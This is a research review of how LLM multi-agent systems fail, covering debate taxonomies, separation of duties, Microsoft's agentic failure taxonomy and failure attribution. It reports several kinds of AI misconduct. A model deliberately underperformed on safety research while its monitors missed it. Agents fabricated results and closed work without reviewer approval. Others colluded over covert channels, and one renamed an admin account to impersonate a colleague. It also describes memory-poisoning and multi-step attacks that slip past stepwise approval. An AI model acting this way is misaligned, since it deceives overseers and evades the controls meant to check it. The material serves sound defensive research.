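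The researchers ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, covering finance, medicine, ethics, coding and other subjects. The teams typically had three, five or seven agents and used open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 lasted more than one round, and the taxonomy is based on these.

Pitre and colleagues set six broad categories in advance. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each run and proposed tags, which the team grouped into 26 narrower labels. To check the labels, people described the errors in 200 runs without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the narrower labels.

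| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failed runs | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group doesn't repair an error, or loses the repair. | 94.9% | Wrong framing persists after a correction (1,993 runs) |
| Consensus and decision | Agents agree too early or keep switching answers. | 83.4% | Premature consensus (1,913) |
| Coordination | A moderator, hierarchy or division of roles causes or worsens an error. | 53.0% | Moderator or hierarchy failure (1,379) |
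| Tools and evidence | Agents don't find, read or share evidence correctly. | 44.5% | Failure to find evidence or match it to the question (715) |
| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the task or draws an invalid conclusion. | 43.3% | Unsupported assumption or guess (764) |
| Communication | Agents don't exchange or challenge each other's reasoning effectively. | 14.2% | Contribution with little or no content (186) |

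One run can belong to several categories. Communication in the narrow sense is the smallest category, and only 29 runs had the label "poor information sharing", but data gaps made up 29% of the errors in AgentAsk. The difference is probably because debaters usually work on the same question and see each other's reasoning, so they have little to leave out, whereas agents that divide a task may each have information that the others lack.

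The 94.9% figure for recovery is partly true by definition, since a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost necessarily failed to correct an error. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures, and errors with tools or evidence appeared in 39% of successes and 38% of failures. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of successes and 71% of failures, and persistent wrong framing in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. These differences are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the model that labelled the failures was told they had failed, while the one that labelled the successes wasn't told the outcome.

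Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. After a premature consensus, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool result and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction as agents at the same point in other debates. These are associations, and a difficult question could cause both the premature consensus and the later errors. Agents corrected local mistakes, such as misreading the question, more easily than a wrong framing that the whole group had adopted.

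Groups that started with a wrong majority reached the right answer about a third of the time. Groups that started with a correct majority lost it about 9% of the time, so on balance debate improved on the first-round majority. The effect depended heavily on the subject. On medical questions, 56.2% of all debates moved from a wrong majority to a correct answer, and 0.4% moved from a correct majority to a wrong answer. On ethics questions, 3.3% improved in this way and 12.3% got worse.

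Pitre and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict, after each round of a debate, whether one of three errors would begin in the next round. The model used the pattern of answers and confidence scores but none of the text. They tested it on 304 debates, half of which had correct outcomes.

| Error starting in the next round | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
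| Premature consensus | 0.60 | 0.69 | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 0.52 | 0.70 | 58% | 55% |
| Failed recovery after an agent gives no answer | 0.88 | 0.74 | 89% | 69% |

These numbers don't support the "very high recall" promised in the paper's introduction. A rule that warns whenever agents disagree had a recall of about 0.97 for the first two errors, but more than half of its warnings were false. For the third error, warning whenever an agent gives no answer did about as well as the trained model. GPT-4.1-mini, which read the full discussion, did worse than the trained model on all three errors.

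The taxonomy also leaves out the 332 wrong runs that ended after one round. In a standard debate, this happens only when all the agents immediately agree, so the missing runs include cases where every agent made the same mistake. Pitre and colleagues also note that their debates don't cover agents that work mainly through files, tools or shared memory, as many coding agents do.

### How the pattern of connections matters

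*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* compares 851 MAST traces by how the agents were connected. ChatDev is a chain, Magentic-One is a star, and MetaGPT has a message pool that all the agents can read. The mix of failures differed between them far more than chance would explain (χ² = 409.9, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). The chain had a disproportionate share of withheld and ignored information, which makes sense because a fact dropped at one stage has no other route to the later ones. The star had more verification failures. In the shared pool, agents more often failed to ask for clarification, drifted from the task or acted against their own reasoning. The paper renames several MAST modes, for instance calling a failure to ask for clarification a "specification violation", so its explanations are less reliable than its counts.

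Each pattern comes from only one system in these data, so the differences could come from the prompts, tools or tasks of ChatDev, Magentic-One and MetaGPT rather than from how their agents are connected. The researchers also built these three patterns, and a fourth in which agents work as equals, in a single codebase and ran them 408 times. They describe the associations in those runs as qualitatively consistent, but they had planted faults in most of the runs, so the mix of failures partly reflects their choices.

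The study then tested whether a model diagnoses failures better when given the pattern. The judge model received the trace, the pattern, the usual failure rates for that pattern and a short description of its typical problems. The study scored its diagnoses by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 modes, which gives rare and common modes equal weight.

| Traces | Judge | Trace only | With information on connections |
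|---|---|---|---|
| 851 MAST traces | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 MAST traces | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 runs with planted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 961 runs with planted faults | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The cheaper model's score doubled on the MAST traces, almost reaching the stronger model's unaided score. It did nearly as well (0.346) when another model inferred the pattern from the messages, which worked for 93.8% of these traces. But the failure rates came from an earlier release of the data, and because each pattern matched only one system, they also gave the judge information about how that system usually fails. On the planted faults, which came from other systems, the cheaper model gained only 0.017. Information about the connections probably helps a little in general, while a particular system's failure record helps a lot.

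Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to isolate coordination, which they define as a layer that developers can specify separately from the agents and the information available to them. This layer covers who may send messages to whom, who decides, when agents act, how the system combines their outputs, when it stops, and what it does if an agent fails to respond.

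They compared five arrangements on 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template throughout. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

| Arrangement | How it works | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Three stages for research, analysis and forecast | 0.153 | $0.36 |
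| Independent ensemble | Three agents forecast separately and the system combines the results | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | A planner splits the question among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | Agents read each other's forecasts and revise | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Forced consensus | Agents revise until they nearly agree, for up to three rounds | 0.181 | $0.10 |

None of the differences between pairs was statistically significant, even before correcting for ten comparisons (the smallest p-value was 0.075). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that they would need 400 to 500 questions to confirm that forced consensus is worse than the others, and over 1,000 for the remaining pairs. The costs differed much more clearly. The independent ensemble was cheaper and slightly more accurate than the orchestrator or the debate.

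They had also predicted how each arrangement would fail. As expected, forced consensus was the worst at separating events that happened from events that didn't. They expected the orchestrator's probabilities to be well calibrated, but those probabilities were among the worst calibrated. By the paper's count, three of the five predictions held, one of them only in part.

Pitre and colleagues' comparisons support the same conclusion. Giving agents retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two datasets from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither going from three to seven agents nor adding a hierarchy significantly changed the failure rate, though the hierarchy did reduce switching between answers. So far, there is better evidence that connections between agents change how a system fails than that they change how often it fails, which seems to depend more on what the agents know.

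### The objection about message formats

Cemri and colleagues argue that requiring agents to use a standard message format, one possible fix for poor handoffs, doesn't address the failures they saw. Agents in the same framework, writing in plain language, still failed to pass on what others needed because they misjudged what the others knew. A standard format can make a message readable without helping the sender realise that the receiver lacks a fact.

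*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) goes further, arguing that models built to continue a single stream of text lack the structure to track several agents' roles and states, so the fix has to come from model design. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects the problem to a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model can answer questions about what a partner knows without acting on that knowledge.

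One reply is that formats can also specify content. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that hands over a claim as separate fields for the policy number, date, amount and supporting documents, rather than a paragraph. It also cites GitHub's engineers, who attribute unreliable handoffs to "missing structure, not model capability". With required fields, the developer decides in advance what the receiver needs, so the sender doesn't have to guess. In the sales example, a required field for exclusions would probably have made the planner look for the condition about refunds. This works only for needs the developer foresaw, and an agent can still fill in a field incorrectly.

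It is uncertain how many failures come from misjudging another agent. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 MAST traces labelled with inter-agent failures and found 39 (16%) that they could turn into a clear question about what another agent knew or needed. They had already excluded 258 traces from AG2, where the other "agent" only runs code and has no beliefs to misjudge. The 16% could be too low, since a trace may show the problem without containing enough evidence for a clear question. Still, it suggests that many failures in this category have another explanation.

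In one of the 39 cases, a supervisor worked with account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token. The supervisor misjudged what the other agent needed, but a field that accepted only access tokens would have exposed the mistake. A clarifying question could also have exposed it, even if the developer had not foreseen it. The objection is therefore right about formats that only standardise how messages look, but less convincing against required fields or clarifying questions.

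### What a reviewer at a handoff needs to see

A reviewer can catch some errors by reading the message alone. The instructions for AgentAsk's clarifier list placeholders, mismatched units, broken tables and unclear pronouns as warning signs. To catch many other errors, the reviewer has to compare the message with something else.

| Failure | What the reviewer needs besides the message | What the final output shows |
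|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The request or source the sender worked from, and the receiver's task | Often nothing, because a guess has filled the gap |
| Referential drift | The earlier messages that define the names | Usually nothing, if the result is plausible |
| Signal corruption | The original question, file or tool result | Nothing if the value is plausible, such as 50 unread pages |
| Capability gap | The receiver's role and tools, and the kind of answer required | Often a visible mismatch, such as a description instead of code |
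| Ignored feedback | The feedback and the work that followed | Nothing, unless the reviewer knows what the feedback asked for |
| Premature consensus | Each agent's answer in every round, and the evidence for it | Nothing, since the final answer doesn't record who disagreed |

A MetaGPT trace in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* shows why the message history matters. The reviewer of a file-transfer program asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and they passed the next review. Someone who saw only those tests could reasonably find them correct, since the mistake is obvious only when they are compared with the original request.

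A final reviewer can sometimes catch an error even when the output shows no sign of it. Anyone with the book problem can work out that 60 pages remain without seeing the messages. This is harder when checking the answer would mean repeating weeks of data collection, or when the system has discarded the source. Checking the handoff is most useful in those cases, provided whoever checks it sees the source while it is still available.

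Checking every handoff also turns up many harmless errors. In Pitre and colleagues' sample, 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error. AgentAsk therefore instructs its clarifier not to ask when a missing value doesn't affect the result, or when the next agent can reliably fix the problem without new information.

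## The view that failures come from agents trusting and approving one another

A check at a handoff does little good if the agent that wrote the message can also decide whether it passes. Security engineers and accountants therefore hold that whoever produces work must not approve it, and that nobody should trust an agent just because another agent vouches for it. On this view, a system that breaks these rules is faulty even when its output is correct, because nothing would stop a wrong output.

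*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) defines separation of duties as the principle that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. In a company, for instance, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also authorise the payment, so a false invoice is paid only if a second person is dishonest or careless. The practice comes from accounting, and the US standards agency NIST lists it as AC-5 in its catalogue of security controls.

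Developers of coding agents call the same arrangement a maker-checker split. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classifies 50 published "loops", which are reusable specifications for running a coding agent without step-by-step prompts. The main check was a deterministic test or a fixed rule in 35 loops, a model's judgement in 11, and a person in one. Macedo treats a separate checker as the standard safeguard where a model does the judging. A test gives the same result whoever runs it, though a maker that writes its own tests still has some influence over that result.

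### How agents can approve their own requests

Splitting the work between two agents doesn't guarantee two independent decisions. The security company Kovrr, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), points out that a person can't approve their own request, but agents can do so "by routing through each other". In its example, one agent is allowed to draft payment instructions, another to check only their format, and a third to submit whatever passes. Each permission looks modest, but together they let the system pay out money without anyone deciding that it should.

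People can collude too, but that takes at least two willing employees. An orchestrator that can create sub-agents could create its own approver and write the approver's instructions.

An O'Reilly article describes an assistant that calls one agent to analyse a financial report and another to email the highlights to three people. The logs record which service called which, but nobody explicitly authorised the email agent to read the report. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, the accounting firm PwC recommends that companies assess separation of duties across the whole transaction chain and consider what the agents can do in combination.

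Agents can also trust one another through shared memory. Kovrr warns that if one agent records a wrong account number, later agents will use it without checking where it came from. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs, found a similar hazard without an attacker, in which the system's own verifier produced the misleading material. A reviewer's findings therefore need a recorded source as much as a creator's claims do.

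Kovrr proposes putting agents that propose and agents that approve in separate trust tiers, and blocking all delegation between the tiers. This seems sensible, but Kovrr sells software for governing agents and gives no measurements. Blocking delegation also wouldn't stop agents in different tiers from cooperating through the messages they are allowed to exchange. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls coordination against the objective the strongest threat to using agreement as verification. It cites tests in which most off-the-shelf models showed some tendency to collude when given a covert channel, though models that planned in text to collude did not always do so.

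### What separate roles achieved in a security test

Jing built a control layer with four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval, an executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so even a good argument from an agent can't change its decision. The test had 313 cases, including legitimate tasks, openly dangerous requests and attempts to disguise a forbidden action.

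| Arrangement | Disguised actions that got through (of 117, except where noted) | Legitimate tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A simple rule-based gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| The same, rerun on the real sandbox | 7.6% (5 of 66) | not tested |

Separating the roles left almost a third of the disguised actions unblocked. The sandbox, which limits the files a program can change regardless of who approved the action, caused the last large drop and all the refusals of legitimate work. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Its close match with the real rerun offers limited reassurance, because the five actions that succeeded in the rerun weren't the five the simulation had predicted.

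For comparison, Jing asked three models to judge actions themselves, with a prompt that required explicit approval before anything dangerous. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. But Jing's headline figures, including this one, count a request for approval as an approval, assuming pessimistically that the agent will grant its own request. The figure therefore overstates how badly the models followed the prompt, since it told them to ask for approval.

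Jing's early versions also had two approval defects. The gate approved a description of the work, so someone could change the file between approval and execution. The second defect was that an agent could use the same approval twice. Jing fixed these by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid for only one use. Checking the file again just before execution raised the number of blocked attempts to alter work or misuse an approval from 19 to 28 of 31. Jing did not test agents that collude, so the experiment doesn't show how well separation works when the approver is another agent.

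### LoopSkill: the reviewer may decide but not edit

A system can have several independent reviewers and still let the agent whose work they review overrule them. In *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system for climate research, reviewers running on different models criticise a worker agent's analysis. In four of its case studies, the worker acknowledged a verdict that required a code change but did not formally resubmit the corrected code. It then closed the session without the reviewers' acceptance.

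Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, try to make this impossible. A controller assigns a coding task to a worker, which edits the files and reports back. Software then saves a fixed copy of all the changes and computes a digest, a short code that changes if the contents change. The reviewer receives its own assignment and that copy. It may inspect the work and return a decision, but it may not make repairs.

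Only a separate program called the State Gateway can record progress, and it accepts a review only if the task, report and digest all match. Without this check, a reviewer could approve one version of a file while the system releases a later version with the same name. Nguyen and Tran's verifier also decides without editing, but LoopSkill adds strict rules about which work the decision covers. Matching digests prove that the reviewer looked at the right patch, but the patch could still be wrong.

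Zhao and colleagues tested the design on 20 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, allowing 30 minutes for each attempt. They evaluated the patches with a hidden set of tests.

| Arrangement | Correct patches | Runs scored |
|---|---|---|
| One coding agent | 14 | 20 |
| A coding agent and a separate reviewer, with at most one return for changes | 11 | 19 |
| LoopSkill, with a controller, worker, reviewer and gateway | 7 | 19 |

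On the 18 tasks that allow a direct comparison with simple review, LoopSkill solved none that simple review missed and failed four that simple review solved, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.125). The evidence is stronger in the comparison with the single agent, where LoopSkill solved none that the agent missed and failed six that it solved (p = 0.03). But the researchers had planned 140 runs and cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, so they rightly call it exploratory. It is also much too small to show whether separate review raises accuracy.

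None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached formal completion, although the system produced seven correct patches. Eight runs failed because a report didn't match the recorded work in the required way, and six because of problems with setup or identity. Three stalled after messages went missing, and two broke a rule during startup. The models often had to copy long identifiers and digests into strict forms, and a small error could block a good patch.

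These failures are better evidence of a problem with the paperwork than with separation of duties. Zhao and colleagues propose letting ordinary software fill in the identifiers, so that the models only have to make decisions about the work. That would probably help a lot. The study measures how much time the strict rules take, but not how many tokens or how much money. It also gives no false accept rate, so readers can't tell how much wrong work the rules keep out.

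### SetupX: one agent investigates and another adjudicates

Giving the reviewer the last word creates a different risk, because the reviewer may be wrong. CMIP-Forge's reviewers sometimes invented plausible-sounding physical constraints, and the paper notes that a worker with correct output has no good way to tell that the criticism is mistaken. The paper suggests adding an arbiter that runs small experiments to settle such disputes.

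*SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to judge whether an agent has set up a software project properly. After the setup agent finishes, a second agent, the Prosecutor, reads the log, checks that the main components load, tries some of the commands in the project's instructions and runs the tests. It then files specific charges with evidence, following the rule "when in doubt, prosecute".

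A third agent, the Judge, runs one or two commands of its own to check each charge. It dismisses a charge if the evidence doesn't support it, or if the problem comes from an optional component or an outside cause. The setup fails if the Judge upholds any charge. This check lets the Prosecutor be suspicious without causing a false reject every time it's wrong. But the Judge considers only the charges it receives, so it can't correct a false accept caused by a problem the Prosecutor missed.

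On 100 Python projects, SetupX passed this review 92% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Code and 59% for the best specialised tool, ExecutionAgent. Three specialised tools reported success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher than their pass rates in the review. The gap was widest for EnvBench, where 90% of the projects passed an automatic check for missing components but only 38% passed the review.

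The Prosecutor and Judge scored the work after setup was finished, so the 92% pass rate doesn't measure how much they improved it. SetupX also has a read-only verifier that gives feedback during setup, and a database of past fixes. Removing the database lowered the pass rate to 82%. The comparison with the tools' own signals shows that those signals are weak, but not how often the Judge's verdict is right. The setup agents, the Prosecutor and the Judge all used the same model, qwen3.5-plus, so separating their roles did not protect against errors that the model makes in every role.

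The paper compares the costs of using different models, not the cost of adding reviewers. Replacing qwen3.5-plus with Claude Opus 4.6 left SetupX's pass rate at 92% and raised model costs more than tenfold.

### Microsoft's taxonomy

LoopSkill and SetupX mostly guard against mistakes, while Microsoft's taxonomy pays more attention to attackers who exploit trust. Bryan, Severi and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis for the April 2025 version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. This is an engineering method for listing the ways a system could fail and the consequences of each. They covered both existing agents and ones that developers were still planning.

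The taxonomy classifies 27 failure modes as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. Security failures damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 4 modes, such as an agent putting its goal ahead of users' safety | 6 modes, such as one agent impersonating another |
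| **Existing** | 7 modes, such as misinterpreting instructions | 10 modes, such as bypassing human approval |

Each entry describes a failure, usually with its likely effects and an example. In one example, a system decides by consensus, and an attacker adds agents that all vote the same way, so the attacker's choice appears to have independent support.

The whitepaper also includes a small experiment in which the researchers planted a false instruction in an email assistant's memory. The assistant followed it in 4 of 10 relevant cases. When they changed the assistant's prompt to encourage it to consult its memory, the rate rose above 80%. The new prompt, which would normally make an agent better informed, made this one easier to mislead because the assistant didn't check where its memories came from.

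These are the seven categories that Microsoft added in June 2026.

| Added category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside tool or prompt template contains instructions that change an agent's behaviour. |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task steer the agent towards a different goal. |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or excessive permissions, and the orchestrator doesn't check. |
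| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent. |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps without triggering a safeguard at any one of them. |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits trust in plugins or in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. |
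| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works, for example what makes it ask for human approval. |

Inter-agent trust escalation is the closest match to the rule against vouching. Microsoft proposes giving each agent a cryptographic identity and preventing orchestrators from granting extra permissions because of a role an agent claims for itself. These measures would stop an impostor but wouldn't help when a properly identified agent is wrong, like the planner that forgot the refunds in the invented sales example.

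Microsoft's tests of deployed agents also show why approving steps one at a time can fail. Testers built sequences in which no single step clearly needed review but the combined result did. An approver might reasonably let an agent read a customer file, summarise it and then email the summary, without considering whether the information should leave the company. In some tests, a whole attack ran without any human interaction after the user started the agent.

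To make approval more reliable, Microsoft recommends splitting bundled actions into their parts and describing them from the actual tool calls, not the agent's account. It also recommends that fixed rules, not a model, determine when to ask a person, and that actions that are harder to undo require stronger approval. Splitting up actions helps when a bundle hides one harmful part, but it also creates more requests, and an overworked approver may stop reading them. It doesn't help when each step looks harmless on its own. Microsoft says catching those cases requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the tested systems couldn't do.

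OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own use of a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access for a limited group.

Microsoft's testers were trying to cause failures, and its summary doesn't report how often they succeeded, so the results can't show how often ordinary runs fail.

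### Where taxonomies record a failure of separation

Suppose a system lets a coding agent approve its own patch, and the agent approves a faulty one. An annotator using MAST would probably label the failure "no or incomplete verification" or "incorrect verification", or perhaps "disobey role specification" if the system had assigned the approval to someone else. None of these labels shows that the agent was able to approve its own patch.

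*Viva La Vida* classifies its verifier's failure under the same two verification modes and also explains the mechanism. The system treated an error hit by any checker as a rejection and required every checker to agree, so one broken checker can block correct work even if all the others accept it. The MAST labels show that verification went wrong, but an engineer would need to know the mechanism to fix it.

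*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) has a category for self-verification and review, with six modes that include superficial self-review, inventing errors in correct code, and noticing a severe flaw but delivering the work anyway. The mode closest to a failure of separation of duties is "lack of adversarial perspective", in which an agent evaluates itself without being critical enough. That mode describes how the agent carried out the review, whereas separation of duties concerns whether it should have been making the decision at all.

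*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) uses agents to look for software defects and groups its failures into five categories, one of which is validation failures. It also documents three cases in which all the agents agreed on a wrong finding, possibly because they had learned similar assumptions in training. The paper treats such agreement as a recurring pattern, not a separate category.

Zhao and colleagues come nearest to naming the problem of agents approving their own work. They list "authority collapse" among the threats LoopSkill should resist, and it covers a worker that tries to approve itself and a reviewer that edits the work. But their table of observed failures sorts runs by where the process stopped and has no entry for authority collapse. Microsoft's categories cover false identities, wrong permissions and bypassed human approval, which are ways the separation between creator and approver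 can break down. None of these taxonomies has a separate category for self-approval.

This gap comes partly from how researchers build taxonomies. Before any money goes missing, an auditor can report that one employee both enters and approves payments. Someone labelling failed runs usually notices the same weakness only after bad work has got through, and then labels the failure as a bad check. The published counts therefore don't show how many systems let creators approve their own work, or how many failures that permission causes. To measure either, researchers would have to record who could approve what in each system, including the systems that succeeded.

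Taxonomies of honest mistakes also leave out agents that quietly do worse work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when coding tasks were framed as safety research and 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. OpenAI also reports that its monitors had not flagged the behaviour in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it.

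## The view that a failure must be traced to its origin

A label such as "incorrect verification" identifies a symptom but not where the error entered the run or what a check would have had to inspect to stop it. In the invented sales example, an annotator could reasonably give this label to the reviewer's approval, but a stricter code reviewer wouldn't have helped, because the planner had left the refunds out of the brief.

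Researchers who take this view trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it, a task they call failure attribution. The standard test is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of research tasks for AI assistants. Magentic-One produced 58 long runs, and CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager agent assembles a team of experts for each question, produced 126 short ones. For every run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

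Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, a web-surfing agent retrieved the right table, so a check on its work would have found nothing wrong. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth on one of them. This was the decisive step, although the symptom appeared only at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six.

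### How well models find the decisive step

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the exact decisive step, while agent accuracy only requires it to name the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is coarser, because an agent may act many times and a method can blame the right agent for the wrong step. Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the best method in the original Who&When study found the agent in 53.5% of runs and the step in 14.2%.

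Newer methods reorganise the log before asking a model for a verdict. Deng and colleagues have a model map which steps used earlier instructions, results or claims, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has an agent build a similar map and trace backward through it. The agent may blame an earlier step only when the log shows that the later step's error came from it. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and selects the steps connected to it by assignments, handoffs or repeated details, which saves tokens.

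| Study | Runs | Average length | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 22 steps | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all | 22 steps | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, short runs | 9 steps | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, long runs | 52 steps | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, a set of 1,140 longer runs | 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

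The studies used different models, and Luo and colleagues gave their models the correct answers to the Who&When tasks, so small differences between the studies' scores mean little. Run length has a clearer effect. A random guess would be right in over a tenth of the short runs, so 55% on those runs is less impressive than it looks. On the long Who&When runs, the highest score in Luo and colleagues' comparison was 36%.

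The new methods help more with naming the exact step than with finding the right area. In Deng and colleagues' tests, their method came within three steps of the decisive one in 69% to 72% of runs, while giving a model the whole log did so in 61% to 73%. An engineer who only needs to know where to start reading may gain little from the extra analysis.

How a run is presented matters a lot for weaker models. Bakish and colleagues found that grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the short runs from 21% to 48%, but raised Claude Opus 5's by only about two points.

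*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a larger test with 12,326 failed runs. It replayed successful runs up to a certain step and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it kept only the injections that turned a success into a failure, so the cause of each failure is known. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step of the error in up to 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs.

But planted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. It couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run, yet it picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. In one of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and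 Gao filled in the missing reasoning. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so they probably weren't relying much on where the reasoning stopped.

Failures that arise naturally in long runs remain hard to locate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which annotators marked the first mistake in runs by single agents doing software, computer-use and science tasks. The best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A much smaller model, trained for the study on such labels, did better. Using it to choose among several attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%, though generating the extra attempts requires more computation.

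### What Wang and colleagues recorded

Designers need more than the exact step where a failure began to decide which check to add. They also need to know what information was wrong, how the error spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) collected these details for 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST data.

A run from another collection illustrates the method. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a software repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

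| Part of the record | In this run |
|---|---|
| Origin: the step where the error entered, and its kind | The agent decided to rename an account instead of searching the directory. |
| Spread: where later steps reused the error | The agent went on believing that it had asked Alex. |
| Evidence: anything that contradicted the error | Two tool results showed the mistake. |
| Detection and response | None. |
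| Symptom: the failing output, or the end of the run | The agent was still waiting when the run ended. |
| Recovery: whether restoring the agent's own state would be enough | No, because the account would keep its new name. |

The full record has 38 fields, including a list of controls that could have caught the error. Every field that refers to a step must point to a particular place in the trace, so readers can check it.

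### Where the errors entered

Errors in the Who&When runs usually entered early. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run's length, or 5.5 steps. The longest gap was 126 steps.

Of the 95 failures, 40 began with a wrong decision made with adequate information. Another 25 began with a fabrication, in which an agent claimed a fact or result it had never obtained, or a check it had never run. Some agents passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which then reported success. In 71 runs, the first error was in the system's knowledge of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed.

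Thirteen errors occurred before the main work began. Ten were in CaptainAgent teams whose manager passed on a garbled or different task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

In Who&When, fabrications started 39% of CaptainAgent's failures but only 7% of Magentic-One's, so a rule against unsupported claims would probably help CaptainAgent far more.

In the 88 Who&When runs, people labelled the decisive step, the one whose correction would have saved the run. Wang and colleagues instead identified the origin, where the information first went wrong. The two matched in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. It came later in the other 11, mostly because agents had repaired the error at the labelled step and a different one caused the failure.

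Some failures have more than one origin. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed, so correcting the first might not have prevented the failure.

### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the failure. In 32 of these, it was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 60, an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

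An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The flag came from the agent that had made the mistake or its orchestrator in 17 runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from another agent in 3. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response removed the error completely, and 4 removed part of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but left in place the belief that had caused the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, often noticed that it was in a loop, made a new plan and entered another version of the same loop.

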